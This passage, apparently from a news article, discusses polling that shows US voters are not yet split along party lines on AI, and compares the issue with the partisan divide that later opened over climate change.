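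Most voters may not yet have a party line to follow on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey, called the issue "up for grabs". Climate change was once in a similar position. In 1997, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after the parties' leaders had taken opposite sides, the gap was more than 30 points.
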